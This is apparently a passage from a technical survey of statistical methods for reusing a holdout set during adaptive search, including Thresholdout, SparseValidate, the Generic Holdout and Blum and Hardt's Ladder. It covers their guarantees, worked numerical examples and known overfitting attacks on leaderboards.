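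P(S = s | Y = y) ≤ 2ᵐ · P(S = s).

If an output carries at most m bits of max-information about the held-out set, seeing it makes no held-out set more than 2ᵐ times as likely as before. A relaxed version ignores outcomes with a total probability of about β. With this version, if a bad event has probability at most p for every output fixed in advance, its probability in the adaptive search is at most 2ᵐ·p + β. Apart from the added β, m bits of max-information therefore raise the bound by the same factor as m bits of description length.

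Both earlier measures convert into this one:

- An output with 2ᵇ possible values has max-information of at most b + log₂(1/β).
- An ε-private output computed from n independent tasks has at most log₂(e) · (ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2)).
- If the tasks aren't independent, the bound for an ε-private output rises to log₂(e) · εn.

Max-information adds up over adaptive steps, and so do the values of β. Suppose the company returns one score with Laplace noise of scale 4 points (ε = 0.05) and then gives ten yes/no replies. With β = 0.01 for each part, the noisy score contributes at most 3.5 bits and the replies at most 16.6. The total of about 20 bits gives a half-width of 13.5 points at 95% confidence. If the tasks were dependent, the bound for the noisy score alone would be 36 bits.

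Dwork and colleagues proved the conversion only for δ = 0, which covers Laplace noise but not Gaussian noise.

### Average bias and confidence intervals

Max-information is a worst-case measure over outputs. Mutual information is the corresponding average. For two random variables X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · ln( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ),

and it is zero when they are independent. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use it to limit the bias of a reported result. Let T be the analyst's choice of which candidate to report and φ the list of held-out scores of every candidate the analyst might have chosen. For scores between 0 and 1, the average gap between the reported score and the chosen candidate's population score is at most √(I(T; φ)/2n).

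If the analyst chooses without looking at the scores, I is zero and so is the bias. If the analyst picks the best of k equally good candidates with independent errors, I is ln k, and the bound grows as √(ln k), as does the amount by which luck inflates the winner's score. For 1,000 candidates and 500 tasks, the bound is 8.3 points. In other cases, it depends on how strongly chance affects the choice. Suppose one of the 1,000 candidates is so much better that it would win on 95% of fresh validation sets, with the other wins spread evenly over its rivals. Then I is at most 0.54 and the bound on the average bias falls to 2.3 points, whereas worst-case bounds stay the same when there is a clear winner.

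*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extends the result to an infinite set of candidates by measuring the information between the whole held-out set and the chosen candidate. This quantity is never smaller than Russo and Zou's measure, but it is often easier to calculate.

Mutual information can also be infinite when the data take continuous values. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) avoids this with another thought experiment. For example, 500 pairs of tasks are drawn, and a coin flip for each pair decides which task goes into the held-out set. The experiment measures how much the output reveals about the coin flips to someone who already knows all 1,000 tasks, which cannot exceed 500 bits. The paper also bounds the average squared error, in which errors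 in opposite directions cannot cancel.

A limit on the average bias is weaker than a confidence interval. A score that is 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half has an average bias of zero. The average bias can also be small when rare errors are very large. For example, a mechanism for 500 unpredictable yes/no tasks could print all the answers one time in 50 and otherwise print nothing. It would reveal ten bits on average, and the average bias would be at most one point. But in 2% of searches, the final candidate could score 100% while guessing at random on new tasks, and no interval narrower than 50 points would cover that error. If the company instead limits every transcript to ten bits, the chance of an error above 14.6 points is less than one in a million.

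The price of converting an average into a guarantee is visible in Xu and Raginsky's formula for the number of tasks. For scores between 0 and 1 it is

n = (2/τ²) · (I/β + ln(2/β)).

The mutual-information bound divides the information by the failure probability, whereas the description-length bound adds the number of bits to ln(2/β). For one bit of information and an error of 10 points, the mutual-information bound requires about 3,500 tasks at 95% confidence and 14,900 at 99%. With a one-bit limit on description length, the requirements are 219 and 300 tasks. Part of this gap is unavoidable because, as Dwork and colleagues note, low mutual information alone cannot make bad events extremely rare.

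### Using the queries actually asked

Differential privacy protects against every possible next query, although a real search asks only some of them. Shenfeld and Ligett (2023), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, give an exact formula for the harm to a particular query. Let v be the transcript so far, q(x) the next candidate's score on task x, and K(x, v) = P(v | x)/P(v) the factor by which the transcript makes task x likelier. Then

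posterior average of q − population score of q = Cov(q(X), K(X, v)),

where X is a random task from the population. A transcript can therefore reveal a lot about the tasks and do no harm, as long as the next candidate's successes are unrelated to what it revealed. Privacy keeps K close to 1 for every task, which is sufficient but often more than a search needs.

Using this formula, they show that Gaussian noise can be scaled to the standard deviation of a query instead of its full range. The gain is modest for a single pass rate but can be large for a comparison between similar versions. If two versions disagree on 5% of tasks, the difference between their scores on one task can range from −1 to 1, but its variance is at most 0.05. For an error of 2 points, the required number of tasks falls by a factor of about 80, ignoring constants and logarithms. The mechanism must be given a bound on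 the variance, and if this bound is too small for one query, the error of later replies grows.

Nikolov and Tang (2026), in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries*, use similarities between queries to reduce the error. They arrange the queries in a matrix Q, with a row for each query and a column for each possible task, and replace the error k^(1/4)/√n with √(γ₂(Q)/n), up to logarithmic factors. γ₂(Q) measures how efficiently a mechanism can build all the answers from shared, simpler measurements. It is at most √k, which gives the old error rate, and at most 1 if all the queries are the same. For a prompt search whose candidates mostly agree, γ₂(Q) could be well below √k.

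The two researchers had expected to prove that adaptive queries make such savings impossible. While they were working on the proof with the language model GPT-6 Astra, the model proposed an algorithm that refuted their conjecture, and they developed the algorithm into their main result. For a pipeline search, the gain is still theoretical, because the logarithmic factors include powers of log N, where N is the number of possible tasks. If the tasks are questions of just 125 characters, at eight bits per character, log N is already about 700.

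## How does Thresholdout work?

Thresholdout, the reusable-holdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, uses up some of the holdout's protection only when the holdout score clearly differs from a score the analyst already has. A mechanism that adds noise to every score uses up some of that protection on every query, even when the reply only confirms what the analyst could have worked out from other data.

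Thresholdout needs two sets of labelled tasks, a training set and a holdout. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can access the holdout only through the algorithm. If a candidate's average scores on the two sets are close, Thresholdout returns the training score. If they are far apart, it returns a noisy holdout score and deducts one unit from a budget, B. Once the budget is used up, it returns no more scores.

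### The algorithm line by line

Whoever runs the holdout sets a threshold T, a noise scale σ and the budget B. Lap(s) is a random draw from the Laplace distribution with scale s.

1. Draw γ from Lap(2σ).
2. When a query arrives, check the budget. If it is zero, give no answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the candidate's average score on each set and draw η from Lap(4σ).
4. If the two averages differ by no more than T + γ + η, return the training average. Keep the same γ for the next query.
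5. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus a draw from Lap(σ), reduce B by one and draw a new γ.

Suppose the company has another 500 labelled questions to use as a training set. It sets T to 5 points, σ to 0.5 points and B to 2. The first γ drawn is +0.6, and the one drawn after the third query is −0.8.

| Query | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | η | Noisy threshold | Reply | Budget left |
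|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 | −1.1 | 4.5 | 71.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 74.0% | 71.4% | 2.6 | +0.9 | 6.5 | 74.0% | 2 |
| 3 | 88.0% | 72.0% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 5.2 | 72.3% | 1 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 71.6% | 4.4 | −1.5 | 2.7 | 71.2% | 0 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 73.6% | 1.4 | – | – | none | 0 |

The third candidate's prompt contains copies of training questions with their answers, which explains its 88%. The fourth candidate's gap is below 5 points but above the threshold, which the noise lowered to 2.7, so checking it used the last unit of the budget. The fifth has the best holdout score, but the company never learns this because no budget is left.

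The replies are also a poor guide to which candidate is best. The second candidate gets the highest reply, 74.0%, although the third did better on the holdout. A search that keeps the candidate with the highest reply will tend to favour candidates that overfit the training set by slightly less than the threshold, T. Adding holdout tasks does not help unless the company also lowers T.

### The guarantee

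Theorem 25 of Dwork and colleagues sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4k/β)), where k is the number of queries. The holdout must consist of n independent tasks, but the training set can be anything. With probability at least 1 − β, every reply is then within τ of the population score, until the training score has missed the population score by more than τ/2 on B queries. For small budgets, the condition on n works out as

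n ≥ 1536 · B · ln(4k/β) / τ².

A second formula, which grows as √B, takes over when B is very large.

The proof divides the error τ into parts. Because the replies are differentially private, each candidate's holdout score is within τ/8 of its population score. A reply differs from the holdout score by at most the threshold, 3τ/4, plus noise of at most τ/8, so the total error is at most τ. By the same margins, a comparison can fail only if the training score differs from the population score by at least 3τ/4 − τ/8 − τ/8 = τ/2, so a candidate with a more accurate training score never uses any of the holdout's budget.

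### Why agreement is free

Replacing one holdout task changes each gap by at most 1/n. Suppose a long run of queries passes the comparison, and the replacement widens all their gaps by 1/n. They would all still pass if γ were also higher by 1/n. Because the whole run shares one γ, this single shift offsets the wider gaps for every query. It changes the probability of the outcome by a factor of at most exp(1/(2σn)), regardless of how many queries are in the run.

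The query that ends the run adds more privacy loss. Its η must fall by up to 2/n to give the same failure, which contributes another factor of exp(1/(2σn)), and releasing the noisy holdout score contributes a factor of exp(1/(σn)). Each failure therefore adds 2/(σn) to the privacy loss, and the whole search is (2B/(σn), 0)-differentially private however many queries pass.

The number of queries k matters only because the largest of k Laplace draws grows as ln k. To keep all the draws small, σ has to shrink in proportion to 1/ln k. The holdout size n must then grow as ln k, so k can grow exponentially with n. For failures, the sharper composition theorem gives a privacy loss proportional to √B/(σn), so B can grow almost as fast as n². When Hardt announced the method, he wrote that the number of times a holdout can be used grows roughly as the square of its size. That limit applies to failures,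 and the limit on all queries is far higher.

No efficient algorithm can answer more than about n² arbitrary adaptive queries. Dwork and colleagues explain that Thresholdout avoids this limit because it only has to produce its own answers for queries that overfit the training set.

### What the theorem requires in numbers

For an error of 10 points, 95% confidence, 1,000 queries and a budget of 10, σ is about 0.009 points, and the theorem requires 17.3 million holdout tasks. The √B formula would require 849 million.

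Giving every query its own fresh tasks would require far fewer tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, each query needs ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 530 tasks, for a total of 530,000 across 1,000 queries. With a budget of 10, the theorem requires fewer tasks than fresh data only above about 32,000 queries, the point at which both require around 23 million. With fewer than about 6,700 tasks, the theorem guarantees nothing at 95% confidence, even for a single query, because the permitted error would exceed 100 points.

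The requirement is so large partly because the proof is loose. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) derive a tighter bound in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. For the same four numbers and a threshold of one point, their formula gives about 1.9 million holdout tasks, still more than fresh data would need. They also looked for attacks that would make Thresholdout err as badly as the bound allows. With 5,000 data points, the error from their best attack was well below the bound, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

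In another of their simulations, Thresholdout answered 40,000 queries, the most they tried, with errors of at most 10 points whenever the dataset had more than 5,000 data points. However, they had tuned its settings to the simulated analyst, and only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were difficult adaptive ones.

### The experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data with no real relationship between attributes and labels. They generated 20,000 points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and a magnitude of at least 1/√n on each, which is 0.01 for the n = 10,000 points in each set. It then combined up to 500 of these attributes, choosing those with the largest training correlations,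 into a simple classifier.

With an ordinary holdout, the classifier built from 500 attributes scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. A worthless attribute's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each set, so by a normal approximation about 503 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck. Their holdout correlations average 1.5 standard deviations, and combining 500 of them gives an apparent accuracy of 63%. This is the boosting attack with attributes in place of random candidates.

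With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. A worthless attribute's training and holdout correlations rarely differ by more than 0.04, the experiment's threshold. Thresholdout therefore usually returned the training correlation, and the analyst learned almost nothing about the holdout while choosing attributes. By the same approximation, 500 attributes chosen on training correlations alone score about 70% on the training set and 50% on the holdout. That gap is far above the threshold, so Thresholdout returns a noisy holdout score near 50%.

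In a second run, 20 of the attributes weakly predicted the label, averaging +0.06 or −0.06 depending on its value. A classifier using exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout and did not overfit the holdout.

The theorem doesn't cover either run. Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian noise and set T to 0.04 and τ to 0.01, which protects the holdout less than the proof requires. In the theorem, a threshold of 0.04 corresponds to an error of 5.3 percentage points, and guaranteeing that for 10,000 queries takes about 7.3 million holdout points per unit of budget. The experiment had only 10,000 holdout points. The researchers note that they didn't intend the proof's values to be used directly. The experiment is good evidence that Thresholdout protects against this analyst, who makes a common mistake and isn't trying to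 defeat it.

*How to double dip into your holdout set*, a post on Zillow's engineering blog, repeats the experiment with 4,000 rows and 2,000 features. Thresholdout again tracked the accuracy on fresh data, but it overestimated it most when the analyst selected only 10 to 40 features. With so few features, the training score was inflated by less than the threshold, so Thresholdout returned it unchanged.

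### Candidates that memorise their training tasks

Thresholdout saves its budget only if training scores are usually close to holdout scores. That assumption was reasonable for simple statistics such as correlations, but it fails for a model that has memorised its training tasks. Such a model may score close to 100% on them whatever its population score is, so every query about it fails the comparison. If a search fine-tunes a model for each candidate, nearly every query may use up a unit of budget, and the budget has to be as large as the number of queries. For 1,000 queries at the settings above, the theorem then requires 1.7 billion tasks.

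*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) raises this objection for scientific research. When scientists explore their data freely, many hypotheses will fit only the data they explored, and the reusable holdout "would quickly become unusable".

The company can avoid this because the theorem holds for any source of estimates, not just a training set. If memorising candidates usually score 16 points higher on their training tasks, the company could submit the training score minus 16 as its estimate. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that doesn't use up the budget when a candidate does better on the holdout than in training.

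If only a pipeline's prompt changes, there may be no training set, so the company must set aside a separate search set to play that role, on which the optimizer sees exact scores. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* uses a similar arrangement. Its agents study results on batches of training tasks and request a validation score only when a prompt looks promising. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, one revision with encouraging training scores lowered the validation score by 3 points. Thresholdout with a threshold of 5 points could easily hide a drop of that size.

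Small search sets also produce gaps by chance. With 500 tasks in each set and a true score of 70%, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so it exceeds 5 points about 8% of the time without any overfitting. Versions of one pipeline tend to fail on the same tasks, so they will mostly have the same gap. If the search set is easier than the holdout by more than the threshold, almost every candidate will fail the threshold check. Comparing each candidate's gain over the starting version, instead of its raw score, would remove much of the shared gap.

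Even a well-matched search set becomes less reliable with repeated use. An optimizer that picks the best of many candidates on 500 tasks can gain more than six points on them by luck alone. After that, most new candidates will inherit the inflated search score and fail the comparison, so a budget of 10 will last for about ten more queries. The company would then need a new search set.

The comparison can also pass undesirable candidates. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studies programs that automatically rewrite the code around a language model. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the gains on test tasks were large and close to those on search tasks. But the paper attributes 89% of the gain to overfitting, because the evolved code could hard-code solutions that exploited how the benchmark builds its tasks. Since these tricks also work on new tasks from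 the same benchmark, the search scores would be accurate, and Thresholdout would return them without using any of its budget.

### SparseValidate

In the same paper, Dwork and colleagues propose a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which adds no noise. The analyst submits any yes/no test of the holdout, such as whether the median response time is above two seconds, and receives the exact answer. The analyst words each test so that "yes" means failure. The algorithm stops after k answers or B failures.

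SparseValidate's guarantee relies on the search results having a short description. Most answers are "no", so a record of the search needs to list only where the failures occurred. For 1,000 tests with at most 10 failures, that takes about 78 bits instead of 1,000. If a test fixed in advance would fail by chance with probability at most p, the same test in an adaptive search of k tests with at most B failures fails with probability at most kᴮ·p. Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate doesn't require the tests to be averages or have a limited range.

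SparseValidate does not tell the analyst the right value after a failure. Dwork and colleagues suggest allowing L possible replies instead of one, which multiplies the bound by at most Lᴮ. This leads to a noiseless version of Thresholdout. Suppose the company returns the training score when the gap is at most 7.5 points, and otherwise returns the holdout score rounded to the nearest 5 points. For 1,000 queries and 10 failures, counting the transcripts and applying Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 74,000 tasks are enough for the same guarantee as Theorem 25, which requires 17.3 million. Using fresh data would take 530,000.

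Thresholdout has the advantage in theory because its budget can grow as n², while the budget under the counting argument grows only in proportion to n. With the constants in Theorem 25, though, this advantage appears only for budgets in the billions.

Rogers and colleagues extend the counting approach in a method called Guess and Check. The analyst submits an estimate, which can come from any source, along with an error margin. If the holdout score is close enough to the estimate, the method returns the estimate unchanged. Otherwise, it returns a rounded holdout score. Each failed check widens the margins that later guesses need, so the company does not have to fix a budget beforehand.

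### The Generic Holdout

When a search produces mostly bad candidates, it makes more sense to limit the number of successes. Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout does this. The analyst proposes a hypothesis and a statistical test for it, and learns only whether the hypothesis passed. The search ends after a small number of passes, c. If each test would wrongly pass a false hypothesis with probability at most p, the chance of any false pass in k tests is at most kᶜ·p.

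The company could use this to look for a pipeline that truly beats 70%. With 500 tasks, 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a pass mark of 80.0% if the search stops at the first success, the same as for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance. The pass mark rises to 85.4% if the search continues to the third success. Candidates that memorised their training tasks count no more than any other failure. The method works with a few hundred tasks, though it can detect only large improvements.

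The drawback is that the optimizer doesn't learn how close a failed candidate came to passing, or get a score for one that passes. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend using another small holdout to measure the strength of the evidence for any candidate that passes.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, adapt one-bit replies to medical software. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was interested in letting developers update approved algorithms. A developer proposes a series of modifications and learns only whether each is approved. A union bound would divide the permitted error probability among all the 2ᵏ − 1 modifications that k rounds could produce. Feng and colleagues instead pass an approved modification's share of that probability on to later ones, and they account for the similarity between successive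 versions. In their experiments, this approved many more beneficial modifications than earlier methods while controlling the error rate.

### Checking guesses with a median

*Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) keeps differential privacy but replaces the average with a median. The analyst submits a procedure that computes a number from t tasks and a guess at the result. The algorithm runs the procedure on separate groups of t holdout tasks and uses a private form of the median to check whether the guess is typical of what fresh groups would give. It answers "yes" or "no" and stops after B "no" answers. As with Thresholdout, the number of holdout tasks needed grows as √B and ln k.

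The permitted error depends on how much the result actually varies, while Thresholdout's noise depends on the full range of possible scores. This helps with very good pipelines because their results vary less. The standard deviation per task is 14 points for a pipeline that fails on 2% of tasks, compared with 50 points for one that fails on half. The median also suits quantities without an upper limit, such as the cost of answering a question, because a few extreme tasks have little effect on it. However, each group must be large enough to give a useful estimate, and 500 tasks divide into only ten groups of 50.

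### Use in practice

Most published work with Thresholdout consists of demonstrations. *Thresholdout Algorithm* is a package for the statistical language R, and *Testing Dwork's resuable holdout on grid-search* tries a Python version on ordinary parameter tuning. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, a review of machine learning in medical genetics, recommends the reusable holdout as an "intriguing solution" but does not report using it. In its post, Zillow hopes that standard software libraries will adopt it. The post also warns that the threshold is hard to set, since a low one exposes the holdout too often and a high one causes the algorithm to ignore it. According to the post, several separate holdouts work better when a team is able to set them aside.

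The main obstacle to adoption seems to be the amount of data required. Rogers and colleagues blame slow adoption on guarantees that are often no better than those from simply splitting the data. They add that the bounds for a version of Thresholdout for the AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, needed "unrealistically large" datasets. Feng and colleagues make the same complaint about the methods they set out to improve.

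Developers of AI agents also limit feedback, but by simpler means than Thresholdout. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), researchers restrict what an agent can observe about the validation set. The agent-tuning system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) takes only the overall pass rate from its holdout and compares it with the training score, much as Thresholdout does but without noise or a budget. On its largest suite, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the holdout score by 10.5, which the paper treats as evidence that the improvement generalizes. That holdout had only 19 cases, so the 10.5-point rise is a net gain of two passing cases. The other suites had holdouts of four to eight cases.

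## How does the Ladder work?

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for searches that have to deliver their best candidate but do not need an accurate score for every candidate they try. It shows the analyst the best score so far, and updates it only when a new candidate beats it by a clear margin. Unlike Thresholdout, the Ladder needs no second set of labelled tasks and adds no noise.

### Only the best score has to be right

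Blum and Hardt judge a mechanism by its leaderboard error. Suppose the analyst submits candidates f₁, …, f_k, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies, and the mechanism replies R₁, …, R_k. Writing s(f) for a candidate's population score, the leaderboard error is

max_{t ≤ k} | max_{i ≤ t} s(fᵢ) − R_t |.

After each submission, the reply should be close to the highest population score among the candidates so far. It doesn't have to reveal anything about the latest candidate unless that candidate is the best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the "leaderboard principle".

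The weaker aim avoids the limit of about n² adaptive queries for efficient mechanisms. That limit applies to mechanisms that must answer every query accurately, so each answer can tell the analyst something new about the tasks. The best score so far can only rise, and it can't pass 100%. If it rises by at least five points each time, it can rise at most 20 times, however many candidates the analyst submits. For every other submission, the correct reply is the same as the previous one. This depends on a single ranking, because with several criteria many more submissions can be the best on at least one.

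### The algorithm

Whoever runs the Ladder chooses a step size η. For each submission, the mechanism does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the held-out tasks.
2. If this is the first submission, or if the average exceeds the last reply by more than η, reply with the average rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, repeat the last reply.

Suppose the company uses its 500 tasks with a step size of 2 points, and the optimizer submits six candidates.

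| Submission | Held-out score | Score it must exceed | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | – | 70% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 74% | 72% |
| 5 | 75.2% | 74% | 76% |
| 6 | 77.6% | 78% | 76% |

The optimizer can't detect that the second candidate was slightly better than the first, or that the fourth did very badly, because the Ladder returns the previous score in both cases. The sixth candidate is the best, 2.4 points above the fifth, but the fifth's score had been rounded up to 76%, so the sixth doesn't quite beat it by the margin needed for a new score. The Ladder's reply is still within η of the best held-out score, as it always is.

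Such feedback gives little information to an optimizer that learns from near misses. *The Everlasting Database* (2018), which proposes a mechanism that charges for queries, notes that the Ladder can handle exponentially many submissions but gives each user relatively few answers.

### Counting the Ladder's transcripts

The proof uses description length, much as SparseValidate's does, but it lists improvements instead of failures. The list "70 at the first submission, 72 at the third, 76 at the fifth" fully describes the six replies above, because every other reply repeats the one before it.

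If the analyst uses no randomness, all the candidates it might ever submit form a tree, with one branch for each possible reply. To pick out one candidate in this tree, it is enough to write down

- how many submissions came before it, which takes at most log₂(2k) bits, and
- for each change in the reply, when it happened and what the new value was, which takes at most log₂(2k) + log₂(2/η) bits.

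Every change raises the reply by at least η, so the reply changes at most 1/η + 1 times, counting the first reply. The whole description therefore fits into B = (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits, and the tree contains at most 2^B candidates.

As in the general argument for short transcripts, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound cover every candidate in the tree. If every candidate's held-out score is within τ of its population score, then the best held-out score is within τ of the best population score, and the reply is within another η of that. This gives Blum and Hardt's Theorem 3.1:

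P(leaderboard error > τ + η) ≤ exp(−2τ²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4k/η) + 1).

A smaller step η makes the replies more precise but allows more transcripts, which increases τ, since τ is about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The two errors, η and τ, balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and the leaderboard error is then of the same order. The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas with exact scores the error can grow like √(k/n).

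### The guarantee in numbers

With 4,000 tasks, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 30.3 points for a step size of 2 points and 22.8 points for a step size of 10. The lowest bound is 22.1 points, at a step size of about 7. For the company's 500 tasks, the lowest bound is about 45 points, which is too large to be useful.

Part of this comes from loose counting. Zheng simplified the Ladder by dropping the margin and always showing the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. The margin was redundant because rounding prevents any change until a candidate is at least half a step ahead. He also described the transcripts more compactly, and his bound is about 17 points for the same 4,000 tasks and 1,000 submissions. Counting the possible sequences of replies exactly lowers the bound to about 13.5 points.

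In their simulation with 4,000 random labels, Blum and Hardt found much smaller errors, even though they adapted the boosting attack to the Ladder by keeping only the guesses that improved the displayed score. The Ladder's error stayed within what one would expect from the luckiest random guess. For 1,000 guesses, that is about 2.6 points, while the ordinary attack on exact scores would gain about 11 points by a normal approximation.

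The attack fails because the attacker gets too little feedback. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so only seven or eight of 1,000 random guesses set a record. The attacker learns almost nothing about the others, and a vote among so few guesses does little better than the best one alone. The theorem's bound must also cover an analyst who raises the score at every possible step, which this attacker can't do.

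### A version without a step size

The simulation used a variant of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically. A suitable fixed value is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt replaced it with a paired t-test, which compares two candidates task by task.

The mechanism stores the current best candidate's score on each task. For each new candidate, it computes the difference in score on every task and the standard deviation s of these differences. It updates the reply if the new average is higher by more than s/√n, one standard error of the average difference. The new reply is accurate to 1/n, so for tasks marked right or wrong it is the exact score. Blum and Hardt argue that the extra digits do little harm because they add only about log n bits per update, and that the number of updates matters more.

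Pairing makes the test much more sensitive when candidates are similar. Suppose two versions of the company's pipeline give different results on 50 of the 500 tasks. One standard error is then 1.4 points, so the new version needs at least eight more wins than losses. If the test treated the two scores as independent, one standard error would be 2.9 points.

Blum and Hardt call their use of the test "primarily heuristic", and Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this version of the Ladder. The t-test assumes that the candidates don't depend on the tasks, but adaptivity makes them dependent. The test also allows false alarms about 15% of the time, and the mechanism applies it repeatedly without correcting for this.

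Zheng found a way to exploit the Ladder. The attacker submits a list of answers that is half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no in each new submission. If a swap corrects both answers, the score rises by 2/n. The standard error is only √2/n because the two lists agree everywhere else, so the test counts the swap as an improvement and the Ladder reveals that improvement. Changing a single answer would not work because the gain of 1/n would only equal the standard error.

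An honest search can run into the same weakness. If a new prompt changes the results on only two tasks and improves both, it passes the test, but a worthless change that affects two tasks will improve both by chance a quarter of the time.

### The test on Kaggle submissions

Blum and Hardt replayed Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest to see whether the parameter-free Ladder would spoil an ordinary competition. The contest had 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions and 12,000 test examples, of which 3,600 counted towards the public leaderboard. They ran the submissions through the Ladder and recomputed the public and private leaderboards.

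The rankings barely changed. In the top ten, the sixth and eighth places switched on the private leaderboard, and the fifth to seventh places changed order on the public one. These differences were too small to mean much. When Blum and Hardt compared the public leader with the next nine submissions on the private data, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after they corrected for multiple tests.

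This is decent evidence that the Ladder does little damage to a ranking, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in real competitions, because this one had hardly any overfitting to prevent. Scores on the public leaderboard were, if anything, slightly worse than on the private one. The teams had also chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's ordinary scores, so a replay can't show what they would have done if most of their submissions had left their scores unchanged. Blum and Hardt wondered whether the Ladder would lead to better submissions, since teams would have to make significant progress to see their scores move.

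### Several accounts

A competition usually runs a separate Ladder for each team, and the guarantee then assumes that each team has only one account. The first submission from a new account always gets a score. Someone who opens a new account for each submission therefore sees every score and can run the boosting attack as if the Ladder weren't there.

Zheng extended the theorem to a participant with M accounts. Each added account multiplies the number of possible transcripts, which raises the error bound to order (M log k/n)^(1/3). The bound grows faster with extra accounts than with extra submissions, because M is outside the logarithm and k is inside it. Using ten accounts instead of one slightly more than doubles the bound.

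Blum and Hardt offer a more conservative design that doesn't need the assumption. It runs one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, and checks every new submission against the ranks from the top down.

Competitions can forbid extra accounts, but a company can create the same problem without noticing. If it runs ten optimizers in parallel on the same 500 tasks, gives each its own Ladder, and shares results among them, they are equivalent to one participant with ten accounts. Using a single Ladder for all ten would avoid this.

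### Between the two bounds

Blum and Hardt also proved that no mechanism can guarantee a leaderboard error below the order of √(log k/n), even if the analyst fixes all the candidates in advance. If k candidates all score 50% except for one that is slightly better, an accurate leaderboard would reveal the better one, because the displayed score would jump when it was submitted. But if its lead is smaller than about √(log k/n), some of the other candidates will probably look just as good by luck, and no procedure can reliably identify it from n tasks.

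Allouah and Duchi give this bound an explicit constant, showing that guaranteeing an error of τ requires at least ln k/(256τ²) tasks. With 4,000 tasks and 1,000 submissions, this rules out guarantees below 0.26 points. The 13.5 points from exact counting is higher partly because of constants, but also because it falls as n^(−1/3), while the lower bound falls as n^(−1/2). For an error of one point, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound is 10,000 tasks and the Ladder needs a million. With the constants in Zheng's theorem and 1,000 submissions, the Ladder needs about 15 million. He doubted that this would be a good use of labelled data, which could train better models instead.

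Hardt narrowed the gap with the Shaky Ladder, which adds Laplace noise to both the comparison and the released scores. Its error is of order n^(−2/5), up to logarithms. A rough calculation gives this exponent. With noise of size σ, each update has a privacy loss of about 1/(σn). The steps can't be much smaller than the noise, so there are about 1/σ updates, and by the composition theorem the total privacy loss is about 1/(σn) · √(1/σ). This is also the extra error on new tasks, and it equals the noise σ when σ is n^(−2/5).

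Hardt showed that the original Ladder can't match this, using what he calls a shifted majority attack. An attacker who already knows the answers to many easy tasks starts by getting them wrong on purpose, then corrects a few more with each submission. Each submission also includes random guesses on the hard tasks. The corrections raise the score every time, so the Ladder keeps returning new scores. The attacker collects about 1/η useful scores and combines them into a gain of about √(1/(ηn)), the same term that appears in the upper bound.

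Zheng did not know whether the cube-root rate was the best possible. Hardt proved that it is for any mechanism whose new scores stay within 1/(2√n) of the exact held-out average. He includes both versions of the Ladder, but the original rounds too coarsely to meet this condition, so strictly speaking it qualifies only if it reports unrounded scores.

It isn't known whether any mechanism can beat n^(−2/5). Hardt conjectured that n^(−1/2) is achievable, but he also showed that this would be hard to prove, because any leaderboard better than the Shaky Ladder would improve on the best known mechanisms for general adaptive queries. An analyst can use a leaderboard to answer such a query by adding a growing constant to it until the displayed score moves, then subtracting the constant. Each answer pushes the score closer to its ceiling, so a leaderboard accurate to τ/2 yields only about 1/(3τ) answers,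 each accurate to τ. That number of answers is still enough for Hardt's argument to hold.

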